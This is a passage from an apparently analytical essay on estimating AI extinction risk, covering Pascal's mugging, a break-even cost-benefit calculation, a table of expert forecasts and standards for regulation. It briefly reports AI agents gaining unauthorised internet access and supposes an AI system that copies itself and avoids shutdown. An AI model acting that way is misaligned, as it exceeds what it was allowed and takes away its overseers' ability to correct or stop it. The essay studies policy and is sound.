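Several readers of the 2024 essay also objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. This is also a judgement about an unprecedented event, and they have no better reference class or theory for it than Evan Hubinger has for his 10%. They use intuition again when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They reply that her estimate is about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

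They say they discuss only the reasons an estimate might be too high because people are using high estimates to argue for restricting freedom, and whoever wants restrictions has to prove the case. It is reasonable to place the burden of proof there, but ignoring the forecasts, like ignoring the stuck thermometer, gives nobody a reason to think the risk is small.

A government that does nothing is also making a choice. If the risk is real, that choice leaves billions of people exposed to a danger they never agreed to, and they could reasonably reject that too. One reader compared AI to a spaceship of giant aliens. Nobody would have data on how dangerous the aliens were, but people would expect the government to keep them away from the public until it knew more. However, the comparison assumes that the aliens have already landed, while people disagree about whether AI will ever be that powerful.

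Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 essay that the effects of inaction are uncertain. In a passage quoted by the legal journal Jotwell, they say that if superintelligence arrives, people will be better able to prepare for what comes next. Waiting makes sense if the warning comes early enough. But OpenAI took 54 days to trace its agents' unauthorised internet access, even though the agents did little to hide it.

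In the meantime they favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of these would help however AI turns out, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers. AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary defences would work against a superintelligence, and compares relying on them to using a secure web connection against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. That doubt is a reason to take further measures as well as these.

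Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, cautiously and for now, encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The recommendation is sensible only if superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits to outweigh the danger, so they have made a judgement about probability without giving a number.

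### Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying a probability by the size of the harm. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which could be trillions of people. On that view, almost any chance of extinction outweighs everything else a government does. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss.

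*Pascal's mugging* is a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. An unarmed stranger asks a man for $100 and promises to bring him a fortune tomorrow. The man thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger will keep his promise. The stranger then raises the promised sum to $1,000 trillion, which makes the expected return $1,000, so paying looks worthwhile. If the man lowers his estimate, the stranger can promise more.

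Hardly anyone thinks the man should pay, although philosophers disagree about why. One problem is that the stranger has given no evidence and can raise the stakes at will. The man could also invent equally unlikely stories in which paying would ruin him, and he has no reason to prefer the stranger's.

A 1% risk of extinction is a different case. People insure their homes against fire, which is less likely than that in any given year, and an airline that crashed 1% of its flights wouldn't be allowed to fly. The risk is worth taking seriously even without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

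This holds only if the 1% is a considered estimate, and the drop in the college graduates' estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million suggests that it may not be. Someone who says "1%" because no smaller number came to mind, and then relies on the size of the harm, is closer to the man with the stranger. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% risk of billions of deaths would imply drastic policies, but they deny that anyone has a sound basis for the 1%.

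### How high the risk must be for a policy to pay

A government can partly avoid that quarrel by working backwards. Instead of asking what the risk is, it can ask how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a policy costs $200 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, then:

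break-even risk = $200 billion ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million) = 0.00025, or 0.025%

The policy is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, assuming a value of $1 million per life. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that policymakers in the United States use about $10 million, which would lower the break-even risk to 0.0025%.

| Estimate | Risk | Compared with 0.025% |
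|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the Grace survey, median, no deadline | 5% | 200 times as high |
| AI experts in the XPT, median, by 2100 | 3% | 120 times as high |
| Superforecasters in the XPT, median, by 2100 | 0.38% | 15 times as high |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, median, by 2100 | 0.12% | 5 times as high |
| Yann LeCun | Less than 0.01% | Below |
| College graduates asked for odds, median, by 2100 | 0.000003% | Far below |

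The first and fourth rows include some outcomes in which people survive, so they aren't pure estimates of extinction. Even so, the typical superforecaster, the typical worried expert and the sceptics chosen for their doubts about AI risk could all support this policy without settling their disagreement. LeCun and the quarter of superforecasters whose estimates were close to zero could not support it.

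The result also depends on when the danger is expected. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, just below the break-even level, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. If the policy would stop working in 2030, neither median would justify it.

Jones uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for much more spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. He points out that the country in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of his scenarios, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. But he takes the size of the risk from what many experts believe, the step that Narayanan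 and Kapoor reject.

Working backwards relies less on those beliefs, but it doesn't always avoid the dispute. If the policy cost $20 trillion, the break-even risk would be 2.5%, which lies between the XPT experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The answer would then depend on which group the government trusted, and their records don't give it a good enough reason to choose. An estimate that might be 0.1% or 20% is therefore precise enough to decide on the $200 billion policy but not the $20 trillion one.

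### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as any estimate of the risk. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth, the break-even level rises to 0.25%. The policy could even increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would leave everyone relying on the same models, so one flaw or theft could do enormous damage. If the policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut is 2% and the break-even level is 0.125%, slightly above the sceptics' median. If the chances are equal, the expected cut is zero and no level of risk would justify the policy.

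Forecasts of the total risk can mislead here, because forecasters usually allow for what they expect people to do about it. One reader of the 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid we were certain to deflect. The chance of being hit would be almost zero, but we would still have to deflect it. Similarly, a superforecaster may have given a low figure partly because she expects governments to adopt sensible policies. A government deciding whether to adopt such a policy needs to know the risk without it.

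The policy's harmful side effects also count as costs. If it delayed medical discoveries that would have saved a million people, that would add $1 trillion to its cost at the same value per life and raise the break-even risk to 0.15%. A policy can pass this test and still be a poor choice, because preparing for pandemics, for example, might save more lives for the same $200 billion.

The calculation also treats $200 billion spent on research the same as $200 billion lost because of a ban, although only the ban stops people from doing something. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precautions are sometimes warranted before any harm has occurred. But they want a stronger justification for restrictions that are imposed before any harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or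 bypass normal lawmaking. They are writing about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same standard could apply to restrictions meant to prevent extinction.

They give the example of encryption software, which the American government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Anyone who had calculated the costs and benefits of the restrictions beforehand could easily have left out these uses.

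By this standard, a government could fund research or require companies to report dangerous incidents with only a rough idea of the risk. To ban downloadable models, it would need to explain how such a model could lead to a catastrophe, which steps people have already observed, and why a milder rule wouldn't be enough. It could also pass a law now that takes effect only if a named body reports something that both sides treat as a crux, such as an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 20% might both vote for such a law.
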